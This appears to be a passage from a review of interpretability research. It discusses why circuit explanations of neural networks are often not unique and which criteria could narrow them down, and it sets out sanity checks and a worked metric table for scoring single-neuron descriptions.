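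Some evidence suggests that larger networks have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the input statistics while keeping the task the same, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, produced circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The two studies varied different things, so both results could be correct.

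The amount of ambiguity can also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported neuron groups in pretrained language models. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Prediction, control and several criteria at once

Having many explanations of a network may not matter if each one helps people predict and control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this argument using a dispute over a method that searches a network's activity for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that people could still use its explanations to predict and manipulate the network.

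The reply is convincing when prediction or control is the only goal. In the small XOR network, either interpretation is enough to predict the output, but someone who plans to change $h_1$ needs the first one. The reply is less convincing when researchers want to identify real components, as when they match fitted subunits to bipolar cells.

Researchers who do want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They also point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation must pass several different tests and work at more than one level of description.

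Requiring several criteria would eliminate more candidates, but it might not leave exactly one. Stability could be a criterion, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing example images with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit an analyst finds. The proposed test on cascade units could show how much each criterion helps by comparing the number of fitted models that pass on held-out prediction alone with the number that remain after the filter and removal comparisons.

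### Checking scores for descriptions of single units

Many researchers seek a short description of what activates a unit, such as "curves" or "pets", rather than a full mechanism. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 metrics for scoring such descriptions. Each metric compares a unit's activity across many inputs with labels marking which inputs fit the description.

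Two sanity checks test the metrics. The first randomly removes half of the correct positive labels, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how each check changes five metrics for a unit that is active on 100 of 10,000 images and whose original labels match its activity perfectly.

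| Metric | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that fit the description | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision: share of fitting images that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy: share of all images on which activity and label agree | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Intersection over union: images with both, divided by images with either | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
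| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall does not penalize a description for being too broad. If a unit responds only to pets, "animals" scores as well as "pets". Precision has the opposite problem, so "dogs" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out other pets.

Accuracy fails because most units are rarely active, so nearly all images count as correct whatever the description. For a unit active on 1 image in 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0001, less than the drop of 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues required. They found that poor handling of rare activity also explained most of the other failures, including the failure of AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes.

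Only five metrics passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when the researchers sampled only 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, a shortcut similar to one in earlier studies. If the extra labels cover 1% of inputs, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 random inputs has one, so the score often does not change.

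The paper describes passing as necessary but not sufficient. In a further test on units with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Cosine similarity came second, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activity.

The curve-detector study shows why both kinds of error matter. Images that strongly activated its main unit were reliably curves, which is evidence of high recall. But most images labelled as curves seemed to activate the unit weakly or not at all, which would mean low precision. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves in natural images. Their drawn curves avoid both problems but cover a much narrower range of images.
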